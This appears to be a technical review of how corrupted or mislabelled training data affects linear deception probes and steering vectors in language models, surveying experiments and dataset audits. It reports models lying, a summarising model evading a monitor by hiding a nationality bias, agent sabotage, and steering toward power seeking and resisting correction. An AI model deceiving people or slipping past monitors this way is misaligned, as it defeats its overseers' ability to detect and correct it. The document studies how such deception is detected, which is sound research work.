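For a more realistic test, Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT write 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean an area of study. They ran the sentences through four small language models and took the last layer's vector for "field", which had 384 to 768 dimensions. They mixed area-of-study vectors into the farmland vectors, at rates of up to 45%, and tried to recover the farmland average.

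The corrected filter failed badly on all four models, and did worse than a plain average even on farmland vectors alone. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the average of the correct examples. The median of means also did well, as did removing the points furthest from an initial estimate, although that method had been among the weaker ones in the main simulation. Success on simulated normal data therefore poorly predicts which estimator will work on a model's activations.

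Quantum entropy scoring succeeded only with an extra rule that stopped it once it had removed more than a fraction 2τ of the data, where τ is the assumed contamination rate. Without the rule, it did worse than the plain average. In simulations with 20% contamination, the version with the rule lost accuracy when τ was below 20% but not when it was above. Projected gradient descent behaved the same way. When the contamination rate is unknown, overestimating τ is therefore safer than underestimating it with these two methods. Methods that always delete a fraction τ of the data can lose accuracy if τ is too high.

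The filter also failed on vectors from image models, with 5,000 images and 512 dimensions, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain its failure. A likelier cause is that it received the wrong scale. Anderson and Phillips didn't know the true covariance, so they rescaled the data to give the dimensions an average variance of 1, which works only if the variance is similar in all directions.

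### Unequal variance and dominant dimensions

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that true, false, honest and deceptive responses in Llama 3.3 70B have an effective dimensionality below 200, and in one passage below 100, out of 8,192 dimensions. If 100 directions shared all the variance equally, rescaling the average variance per dimension to 1 would give each of them a variance of about 82. The corrected limit for 800 examples is 21, so the filter would treat ordinary variation as contamination.

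Concentrated variance does reduce the number of examples required. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia proved that, for independent examples, the filter's error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}}+\sqrt{\eta\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here tr(Σ) is the total variance and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With 100 equal directions of standard deviation σ, 800 examples and 10% contamination, the two terms are 0.35σ and 0.32σ. More data would thus improve the guarantee only moderately, however large d is.

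This error is proportional to σ, and the deception signal may be small compared with σ. When Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues plotted activations along the directions with the most variance, true and false statements overlapped, so the signal lies mainly in directions with less variance. If each class average has an error of 0.67σ, the theorem limits the probe's angle only when Δ is longer than about 1.3σ.

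In some models, a few coordinates dominate the rest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every model examined so far has a handful of coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones at a single token position. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while it took hundreds in models like Llama 3 8B.

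These outliers make the choice of tokens important. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) located them in fixed dimensions, mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. A value of 8,000 adds 160 to an average over 50 tokens but only 80 to an average over 100. The pooled activation therefore depends strongly on the length of the text, and this variation can hide planted examples from a spectral filter. Leaving out the first token is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove the outliers at full stops.

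### Heavy tails and separate clusters

Heavy tails seem to be less of a problem. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) measured how each class is distributed along the directions of trained probes. Skewness (asymmetry) was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and kurtosis (tail weight, defined here as zero for normal data) was within ±1 in 79%. Most of the very high values came from a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. However, the filter's better guarantees require light tails in every direction, and the paper measured only the directions of probes.

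In Anderson and Phillips's simulations, heavy tails did little harm. With one very heavy-tailed distribution, the corrected filter beat the average of the correct points, because a plain average is a poor estimator for such data. But when the correct data formed three separate clusters, the filter, projected gradient descent and recursive halving all got much worse as contamination increased, perhaps because they removed an entire correct cluster. A dataset that combines several kinds of lies could also form separate clusters.

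### Dependence between examples

The theorems on sample size also assume independent examples. The filter needs only stability, but the proofs use independence to show that a dataset of a given size is likely to be stable. If m examples share a source and any two have correlation ρ, they estimate an average only as well as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent examples.

Activations of tokens from the same text are strongly correlated. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes such correlations to hidden features that persist through a text. Training on every token separately therefore adds much less information than training on the same number of independent tokens would. With 100 tokens per response and a correlation of 0.5 between tokens, each response provides about as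 much information as two independent tokens.

Templates can be worse. The sycophancy dataset of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues contains about 4,000 examples but only four user biographies. If any two examples with the same biography had a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 examples in each class would be equivalent to about 39 independent ones. An error in one biography could also affect a quarter of the dataset. Cutting a long conversation into several examples creates the same problems.

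Contrastive pairs are a partial exception, because their dependence can be useful. In the sycophancy data, both members of a pair have the same biography and question, so much of what they share cancels when the honest average is subtracted from the deceptive average. Filtering each class separately can delete one member of a pair and keep the other, which undoes some of this cancellation. Filtering the differences between pairs avoids the problem in principle, though Anderson and colleagues found no consistent gain from it on steering data.

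### Whitening, projection and regularisation

Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1, which the filter's better guarantees require. Whitening with the contaminated data's own covariance also sets the variance to 1 along the planted cluster's direction, leaving the filter nothing to detect. A robust covariance estimate would avoid this, but the theorem of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues requires about d²/η² examples. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) needs only on the order of d examples, but it fails catastrophically once the contamination rate reaches order 1/√d, or about 1.6% for d = 4,096. Anderson and Phillips did not test robust whitening.

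Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used covariance estimates on clean data to predict how well a probe would transfer to another dataset. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the measured covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix, worked as well as the full covariance. Using only the variance of each coordinate worked much worse. For truthfulness data in Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 44% of the variation in performance instead of 98%. So rescaling each coordinate separately is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for whitening.

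In the same paper, the measured distance between the classes along the best direction was 88 to 478 within-class standard deviations on the truthfulness datasets. For normally distributed data, an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to a distance of only 4.4. The researchers estimated the covariance from fewer examples than dimensions and calculated the distances on those same examples, so most of the apparent separation is probably overfitting.

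Projection to fewer dimensions looks more promising. If researchers could reduce the 4,096 dimensions to 50 without losing the deception signal, the top eigenvalue of 800 clean examples would fall from 10.6 to about 1.6. The planted cluster, with a variance of 3.25, would then stand out if the projection kept its direction, and could no longer influence the probe if it didn't. But keeping the directions with the most variance could discard the deception signal, and planted examples can influence which directions those are.

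*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a projection that uses the concept labels to choose the directions. For ten concepts, the experiment compared balanced training sets with sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The skewed data reduced the steering score of an ordinary centred average by 46%, while the projected version kept 88% of its performance. This is good evidence that projection can remove an unwanted topic from a steering vector. However, the examples were unrepresentative rather than mislabelled or planted, and wrong labels could also distort the choice of directions.

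The evidence for strong regularisation is weaker. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tried penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴ for logistic regression on uncorrupted data and chose 10⁻⁴, close to the weakest. A stronger penalty might still help with contaminated data, since it limits the influence of examples that are far on the wrong side of the boundary. But it also makes logistic regression more like the difference-of-means probe, and the hidden cluster shifts the class average that probe uses by the same 0.5.

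## Experiments that corrupt language-model data on purpose

No published study seems to have corrupted a deception probe's training data at controlled rates and measured the damage. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead varied the number of training rows, from 3,000 to 152,980, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares detectors that differ mainly in the content of their training data. The closest evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers compute in the same way as difference-of-means probes, and from classifiers trained on mislabelled data for other tasks.

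### Corrupting a steering vector

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour instead of detecting it. Researchers compute the vector from responses that do and don't show some behaviour, multiply it by a strength α, and add the result to the model's activations while the model generates text. The strength is positive to encourage the behaviour and negative to discourage it.

Anderson and colleagues tested how well this works with corrupted data. They used three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, survival instinct, and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they used 800 pairs of responses to compute the vector and 200 to test it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how to build such pairs from multiple-choice questions.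 Each pair contains the same question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't.

Anderson and colleagues mainly measured the average gap between the model's scores for the two answers as its next token. They chose α for each model and behaviour using clean data and then kept it fixed, so a corrupted vector could steer badly because it pointed the wrong way or because it was too short. They corrupted up to 40% of the pairs and ran each experiment three times.

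They replaced pairs with random strings of characters, swapped the labels within pairs, or substituted pairs meant for another of the six behaviours. Steering mostly held up under all three until 10% to 20% of the pairs were corrupt. Random text did little harm even at 40%. For most behaviours, swapped labels weakened steering substantially once more than 20% of the pairs were corrupt. Pairs from another behaviour had the strongest effect and could also make the vector induce that behaviour.

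Simple geometry explains most of this. If a fraction η of the pairs is replaced by pairs whose own average difference is Δ′, the new vector is

$$\tilde\Delta=(1-\eta)\Delta+\eta\Delta' .$$

Random text has the same average in both classes, so Δ′ is zero. Swapping labels makes Δ′ equal to −Δ, which gives the factor (1 − a − b) from the earlier derivation, with a = b = η. When the contamination comes from another behaviour, Δ′ is that behaviour's steering vector. The table applies the formula to some of the cosine similarities that Anderson and colleagues measured, assuming Δ and Δ′ have equal length and sampling error is negligible. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

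| Corrupt pairs | Cosine of Δ and Δ′ | 20% corrupt: length left along Δ, and angle | 40% corrupt: length left along Δ, and angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | none (Δ′ = 0) | 80%, 0° | 60%, 0° |
| Swapped labels | −1 | 60%, 0° | 20%, 0° |
| Coordination data with resistance to correction mixed in | −0.67 | 67%, 13° | 33%, 42° |
| Immediate-reward data with power seeking mixed in | −0.12 | 78%, 14° | 55%, 36° |
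| Coordination data with power seeking mixed in | 0.80 | 96%, 7° | 92%, 15° |

The measured vectors followed the same pattern. Random text shortened the vector but hardly turned it, while swapped labels shortened it much more and turned it only slightly. Data from another behaviour systematically turned it towards that behaviour. When the two behaviours conflict, the angle grows much faster than η, which helps explain why problems start around 20%.

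Mixing in data for a similar behaviour gave less consistent results. It sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour, perhaps because the vector came to represent something more general, but it still strengthened the mixed-in behaviour. In a few cases with Mistral and OLMo, data for a conflicting behaviour weakened the intended steering without inducing the conflicting behaviour.

Someone using a corrupted vector might not notice the corruption. A moderately corrupted vector still changes the intended behaviour almost as it should, and corrupted vectors barely changed the model's results on 100 general multiple-choice questions. Anderson and colleagues found similar results when they counted how often the model chose the matching answer. Another language model's ratings of free-form responses were noisier but consistent with these results.

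### What the Lee–Valiant estimator corrects

Anderson and colleagues also replaced the two plain averages with robust ones. The most reliable was Lee and Valiant's 2022 estimator. It starts from the ordinary average, gives full weight to examples in a central region and less weight to the others the further out they are, and returns the weighted average.

When random text corrupted up to 30% of the pairs, this estimator steered as well as the average of the correct pairs. With swapped labels, it nearly matched that average except at 40% corruption. It also removed most of the effect of data from conflicting behaviours.

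For swapped labels the improvement came from the vector's length. The angle stayed about the same as with the plain average. This is what one would expect from weighting by distance. Suppose η of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and both kinds are equally spread out. The measured average then lies η‖Δ‖ from the centre of the correct examples and (1 − η)‖Δ‖ from the centre of the swapped ones. The average squared distance is larger for the swapped examples by

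$$(1-\eta)^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2-\eta^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2=(1-2\eta)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 ,$$

so they tend to lose more weight, and the average moves back along Δ. The gap is 0.6‖Δ‖² at 20% corruption but only 0.2‖Δ‖² at 40%, where the estimator did worse.

The other robust estimators helped less. Anderson and colleagues tried the median of means, quantum entropy scoring and a method that prunes each coordinate, all of which had done well in at least some of the earlier tests by Anderson and Phillips. Most gave almost the same vector as the plain average. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers, although it had nearly matched the correct average on word vectors. The researchers attribute these results to activations that don't follow a normal distribution and to the shortage of examples relative to dimensions. The Lee–Valiant estimator probably has an advantage because it reduces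 the weight of examples according to their distance, without having to decide which ones are outliers. This helps even when the corrupt examples are only slightly further out on average.

The estimator can fail because an example's distance from the average measures how unusual it is, not whether it is correct. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking data into wealth-seeking data, the two behaviours' vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.77, and the robust vector ended up closer to power seeking than the plain one did. The estimator had reduced the weight of correct examples instead of the corrupt ones. This is worrying for deception probes because plausible contaminants, such as role-play, fiction and honest mistakes, resemble lies much more than random text does.

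Anderson and colleagues repeated some experiments with a larger dataset of 8,068 training examples. The results varied less from run to run, but swapped labels and conflicting behaviours did about as much harm as before, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of the damage. The dataset had more examples than Llama 3.2 3B has dimensions (3,072), but far fewer than the d/η² examples that the theorem for normal data requires, which is about 77,000 for η = 20%.

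### From steering to detection

Swapped labels do less damage to a probe that only has to rank responses, because the length of the probe vector doesn't affect the ranking. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about steering, that someone who can retune its strength is almost unaffected by this kind of corruption. Their scores for swapped labels therefore overstate the harm to a detector.

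At 40% swapped labels, however, 800 pairs estimate the direction only about as well as 32 correct pairs would, by the earlier formula for sampling error. The small rotation that Anderson and colleagues measured suggests that the behaviours they studied have a strong signal compared with chance variation. If deception has a subtler signal, as it may well, its estimated direction could become unreliable with fewer swapped labels.

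The length of the probe vector also matters if the threshold stays the same. In the earlier example of two normal classes with averages 3 apart, a well-aligned probe catches 75% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives. If researchers retrain the probe on data with 20% swapped labels and keep the old threshold, measured from the honest average, it catches 19%. Resetting the threshold on correctly labelled honest responses brings recall back to 75%.

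Steering scores understate how much rotating the steering vector can harm a detector. In a preliminary experiment, Anderson and colleagues rotated the vector by a chosen angle by adding a cluster of outliers directly to the activations, so that outliers made up 30% of the data. Steering got worse as the angle grew, but the results varied widely and steering still worked over a range of directions. In some cases a rotated vector did better on average.

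Rotating the probe can reduce recall at a low false-positive rate much more than it reduces AUROC. In the example with averages 3 apart, the 42° rotation in the table reduces AUROC from 0.98 to 0.94, but recall at 1% false positives falls from 75% to 46%, even with a new threshold. The loss could be greater if the probe turns towards a direction in which honest responses vary a lot. The choice of threshold can also matter a lot in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for its probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases when 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, but 18.9% when 1% did.

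A steering score is an average over test questions and involves no threshold, so it can't measure how many honest responses a corrupted probe would flag, or which ones. A probe whose direction has shifted towards power seeking might falsely flag honest discussions of power, but these errors could be too rare to affect the average.

Even without corruption, detection can also succeed where steering fails. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, but steering had no measurable effect on them. So how well a direction steers after corruption doesn't establish how well it detects. The geometry of Δ̃ transfers to probes because the calculation is the same, but the steering scores are much weaker evidence about how probes will perform.

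### Random label flips in 113 datasets

Ordinary classification tasks test probes more directly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 binary classification datasets and trained probes on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising spam to identifying the sport an athlete plays. Several involve judging whether an answer to a question is correct, but none involves judging whether a model lied.

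Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to test sparse autoencoders, which convert an activation into a much longer vector whose entries, called latents, are mostly zero. Many latents correspond to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms. The researchers hoped that a probe using a few such concepts would be less likely to learn wrong labels or other accidental patterns in the data.

Their sparse probe used an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, kept the 128 whose averages differed most between the two labelled classes, and fitted logistic regression to those. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression on the full activation, with an L2 penalty. They randomly flipped 0% to 50% of the training labels, in steps of 5 percentage points, and measured AUROC on correctly labelled test data.

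Sparse autoencoders gave no overall advantage at any flip rate. They won on some datasets, but logistic regression did better on average, as it also did in Llama 3.1 8B. This is fairly strong evidence against sparse autoencoders as a general remedy for random label errors. It is weaker evidence about alarms, because Kantamneni and colleagues measured only AUROC, and it doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern.

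In their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues tried several methods on each dataset and chose the one that did best on validation data held out from the training set. In the label-flip experiment, the validation labels were corrupted too, so they instead compared two methods they had chosen in advance.

When labels are flipped at random, the better method still scores higher on average on the corrupted validation data. But when the classes are the same size, flipping a fraction η of the labels shrinks the difference between two AUROCs by a factor of 1 − 2η. With 40% of labels flipped, a true advantage of 0.05 would appear as only 0.01. The researchers used at most 1,024 training examples and set aside a fifth of them for validation, so each AUROC would have a chance error of about 0.04, and the choice between methods would be largely luck. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because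 they give an advantage to the method that has learned the pattern best.

The experiment closest to deception detection used a hallucination detector. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained *HaluNet*, a small neural network, on a language model's hidden activations and the probabilities of the words it generated. Flipping 5% to 20% of the training labels had little effect, but flipping 30% made the detector visibly worse. HaluNet is not a linear probe, however. Its labels also came from a language-model judge, so the experiment added random flips to labels that already contained an unknown number of errors.

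### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

One of the 113 datasets, CoLA, contained wrong labels before any were flipped on purpose. CoLA is a well-known collection of English sentences, each labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical text. Where the latent and the label disagreed, many of the sentences labelled grammatical were plainly ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

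They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the CoLA label for 25% of them. The dataset's creators had earlier found 13% disagreement using native speakers as judges.

The 25% is probably too high. For example, the three models classified "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical. The sentence is unusual but correct English, with the verb phrase moved to the front for emphasis. Linguists like to use such sentences as examples, and all three models may well make the same mistake on them, in which case a majority vote doesn't help.

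Kantamneni and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on the original labels, scoring them on held-out sentences against the models' labels. Logistic regression, a probe with 128 latents and the single latent were all about as accurate as the original labels. On the sentences where the models' labels differed from the original ones, the single latent did best and logistic regression did considerably worse than either sparse method.

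These results suggest that logistic regression learned to reproduce some of CoLA's label errors, which it couldn't have done if they were random. They don't show that the single latent resists label errors, because any classifier that follows the labels less closely has an advantage on examples chosen because their labels look wrong. If the latent has the same overall accuracy as logistic regression and does better on the disputed sentences, it must do worse on the undisputed ones.

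Logistic regression trained on CoLA's own labels also classified many of the mislabelled sentences as ungrammatical with high confidence, so finding the errors didn't require a sparse autoencoder. A probe can therefore help audit its own training data, at least where correct labels outnumber wrong ones and the mistakes aren't too consistent.

A second dataset, of texts by people and by ChatGPT, had a defect that checking labels wouldn't reveal. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The probes used the last token's activation, so they could learn punctuation instead of authorship. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered the defect through a latent that was active mainly on punctuation, but they could also detect it with logistic regression.

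### Errors between similar cases

Random label flips are convenient for experiments, but real labellers tend to confuse similar things. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They fine-tuned a text encoder, a neural network that reads a message and chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, whereas training a probe leaves the language model unchanged.

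A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri replaced some labels with wrong ones, chosen either at random or as the option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one. They trained a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and character sequences, on the same labels. The table gives the change in accuracy on 1,065 test examples, in percentage points.

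| Training labels replaced | Fine-tuned encoder | Logistic regression on text counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 20%, confusable | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, confusable | not tested | −35.1 |

When 20% of labels are wrong, confusable errors reduce the encoder's performance more than twice as much as random ones. In a task with twelve options, random errors at this rate give each wrong option less than 2% of a class's labels. Confusable errors give the full 20% to a single option, so the wrong labels all favor the same answer. Khan and Misri ran the encoder only once at each noise level and used the test examples to identify the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference somewhat.

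The simpler classifier lost more accuracy in every comparison. It resembles a linear probe in form but takes different inputs, since a language model's activations already organise text by meaning. The encoder also lost more accuracy when it had less data. With 20% random errors, it lost 5.6 points when trained on half of the examples and 3.4 when trained on all of them.

Khan and Misri estimate that the full dataset with 20% random errors was as useful as about 1,100 correctly labelled examples, or 39% of its size. With confusable errors, it was only as useful as 455, or 16%. The earlier formula gives 36% for a difference-of-means probe with 20% of each class mislabelled. This is close to the 39% for random errors, but the agreement may be a coincidence because most of the encoder's tasks had more than two options.

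The errors also changed the encoder's confidence. With the original labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 20% random errors it was 12.3 points below its accuracy, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. An alarm set to a fixed probability would therefore become less sensitive, much as a probe does when it is shortened but keeps its old threshold. Part of this shift may have come from the calibration data, which Khan and Misri took from the corrupted training set.

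There is some evidence that language models' real errors are of the confusable kind. An independent model disagreed with the labels of 3.5% of the test examples. In 16 of 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it picked the confusable option, while choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced about nine. The sample is small, and the study has no human labels.

The comparison doesn't transfer directly to a deception probe with two labels, because each example has only one possible wrong label. But which examples get the wrong label can still vary. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested this with detectors of unsupported answers. Label errors that depended on the example significantly reduced detection, while random errors did not. The paper also cites earlier work in which the text encoder BERT tolerated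 random label errors but not errors from automatic labelling, and in which methods designed for noisy labels sometimes made the results worse.

A probe can fail even when every training label is right, and experiments that flip labels can't reveal this failure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studied models that answered allies truthfully and deceived rivals. A probe trained on conversations with allies to recognise the truth had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every case backwards. In the conversations with allies, the truth label always matched the label for how the model acted, and the probe had learned to recognise the action instead. Training on both kinds of conversation, with correct truth labels, raised the AUROC to 1.000 in all three models tested this way.

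## How often real deception labels are wrong

Audits of deception datasets report figures from under 1% to about a third, but these don't all measure the same thing. Most measure how often a second person or model disagrees with a label, and the second opinion can be wrong too. Some labels also have no agreed right answer.

### Audits and second opinions

The highest figures come from one setting of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers by language models. That setting uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. If a model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question looks dangerous, Liars' Bench labels the wrong answer a lie, on the theory that the model is trying to prevent harm.

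Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP with a "helpful-only" model, one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong answer key, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Spot checks by hand found a similar error rate, so about a third may be mislabelled. The researchers then had a helpful-only model review the answer key behind every Llama 3.3 70B example in the Liars' Bench setting. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

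Ambiguous questions probably explain much of this gap. A model is more likely to change its answer when two answers are defensible, and the dataset labels a change away from the answer key as a lie.

However, a wrong answer key doesn't always make the honesty label wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer under every phrasing, it has probably made an honest mistake, so "honest" is still right. If it believes the wrong answer in the key and then contradicts that answer under pressure, "lie" may also be right. We therefore can't infer much from the 13% about b, the share of honest labels that are wrong. We can treat the 34% only as a rough upper bound on how much bad questions alone contribute to a, the share of lie labels that are wrong.

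Errors concentrated on ambiguous questions aren't random, so a probe trained on data with these errors could learn to detect uncertainty as well as lying. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much the errors affected published results. They also audited another group's independently generated version of the dataset. In that version, the model flagged only one label as outright wrong, a judgment the researchers disputed, and 15 questions as potentially ambiguous.

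People who independently label the same responses disagree less often. For *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled 600 DeepSeek-R1 responses to scenarios that give the model a motive to mislead, such as a financial adviser under pressure to misrepresent risk. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.836 for the responses. If each expert called about half of them deceptive, they disagreed on about 8%. For the thoughts the model wrote before responding, kappa was 0.870, which implies about 6% disagreement under the same assumption. The experts settled their differences by discussion.

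*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied deception in software engineering. Two researchers independently labelled 100 responses, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two agreed on 92% of the 50 responses where the user had asked for something impossible, and on 90% of the 50 where the user had asked for help in deceiving others. Kimi-K2.6, the best of three candidate AI judges, matched 94% of the final labels, and the researchers used it to label all 5,040 responses in the study. With a sample of 100, an observed error rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 12%. The 6% estimate is also slightly too low, because the researchers chose the judge on the same 100 responses.

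Hollinsworth and colleagues report the lowest figure. They had four inexpensive language models read most of the candidate transcripts for the FAR.AI dataset, and kept a transcript only if all the judges agreed with its label. They estimate informally that this reduced the error rate from around 6% to under 2%. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5, then disagreed with 0.74% of the final labels.

The 0.74% figure is not an independent estimate of error, because the researchers had partly fitted the filter to Fable, the model that later graded it. For 13 of the dataset's 28 parts, the instructions to the inexpensive judges included nine rules for resolving unclear cases the way Fable had before. The figure is still good evidence that the labels follow the written definition consistently.

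| Data | Second opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, dangerous questions labelled honest | AI review of the answer key | 13% disagreement |
| Liars' Bench, dangerous questions labelled as lies | AI review of the answer key | 34% disagreement |
| DECOR, 600 responses | Two experts | About 8% disagreement, inferred from kappa |
| SWE-DeceptionBench, impossible requests | Two researchers | 8% disagreement |
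| SWE-DeceptionBench, requests to deceive others | Two researchers | 10% disagreement |
| SWE-DeceptionBench, AI judge | Settled human labels | 6% disagreement |
| FAR.AI dataset after filtering | Claude Fable 5 | 0.74% disagreement |

### From disagreement to error

Disagreement reveals the error rate only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two annotators mislabels a fraction e of the examples, choosing between two labels. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate

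$$2e(1-e).$$

If two labelers make mistakes independently at the same rate e and disagree on 8% of the examples, e is about 4%. But if both make the same mistakes, they never disagree, whatever e is.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used an AI judge to label test data for their probes. The judge reviewed the actions of AI agents doing system administration and marked those that served a hidden sabotage task. In 7% to 24% of the honest runs, depending on the agent, it marked at least one action as sabotage. Almost all of these actions were changes to a firewall. Two further checks, with different information or a different model, confirmed at least 95% of a sample of these labels, so the judge and the checks appear to have made the same mistake.

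The researchers suspect that the errors come from the labelling rules rather than the judges. Under one labelling rule, deleting any firewall block counts as weakening the firewall, even if the main task created that block for the agent to fix. The researchers didn't determine the correct label for each firewall case, so the true error rate is unknown, and having more judges apply the same rules wouldn't reveal it.

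### Labels that depend on the definition

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that some deception labels are undefined, not merely noisy. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Whether a response counts as deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and its behaviour may not be enough to determine either.

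One difficulty is telling a strategy from a conditioned reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The summaries would look the same whether the model was hiding its bias on purpose or had acquired a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say that only further experiments could settle the question, for instance by changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether it adapts.

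Labels can also be wrong when a model is role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing its rigid posture and racing adrenaline. MASK would label this response dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since it may have been playing a part, like an actor on stage. When they asked Gemini who would most probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. This is only suggestive, because the question itself may have drawn attention to the artificial setting.

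Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed what Gemini believed, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a dataset that compared this answer with the model's usual one would label it a lie.

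These cases matter for robust statistics because a contamination rate is defined only if each example has a correct label. These examples have no correct label until someone chooses a definition of deception, and a new definition can change thousands of labels at once. The FAR.AI dataset contains 8,000 transcripts based on MASK, half of them labeled deceptive. If role-played statements no longer counted as deception, up to 4,000 labels would change, about 5% of the deceptive examples in the dataset.

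The main reply is to choose a narrower target, such as the knowing falsehoods that Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect. Their training data consists mostly of statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as a search result. They count the model as believing whatever the transcript clearly establishes, so anyone can check a label by reading the transcript.

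Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but think versions of all three problems remain. A model can produce a false answer by reflex, it may be unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as a falsehood, and a prompt can still change what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues agree that their approach avoids many but not all of the problems. Their rule makes the labels consistent by assuming what the model believes, without showing that the model believes it.

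The narrower target also excludes deception by omission. A response that leaves out a decisive fact but says nothing false can be honest by the FAR.AI definition and deceptive by DECOR's, which covers omission, evasion and vagueness. SWE-DeceptionBench also counts helping a user deceive a third person as deception, even if the model tells the user nothing false. A probe trained on a mixture of these datasets would receive conflicting labels for similar behaviour, even if every annotator had followed the instructions.

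Cooney and colleagues reply more practically that a detector can be useful in an audit if it responds to something that usually accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Its labels then need to record only what the model did. This argument is reasonable for a tool that selects transcripts for closer inspection, but it doesn't support a claim that a model has no hidden goal. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but object that nobody can test this without clear examples of strategic deception.

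### Labels taken from a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning contains an explicit plan to mislead, the label is usually clear. But a model may deceive without writing down its intention, and a labeller who relies on the reasoning will then mislabel the response as honest.

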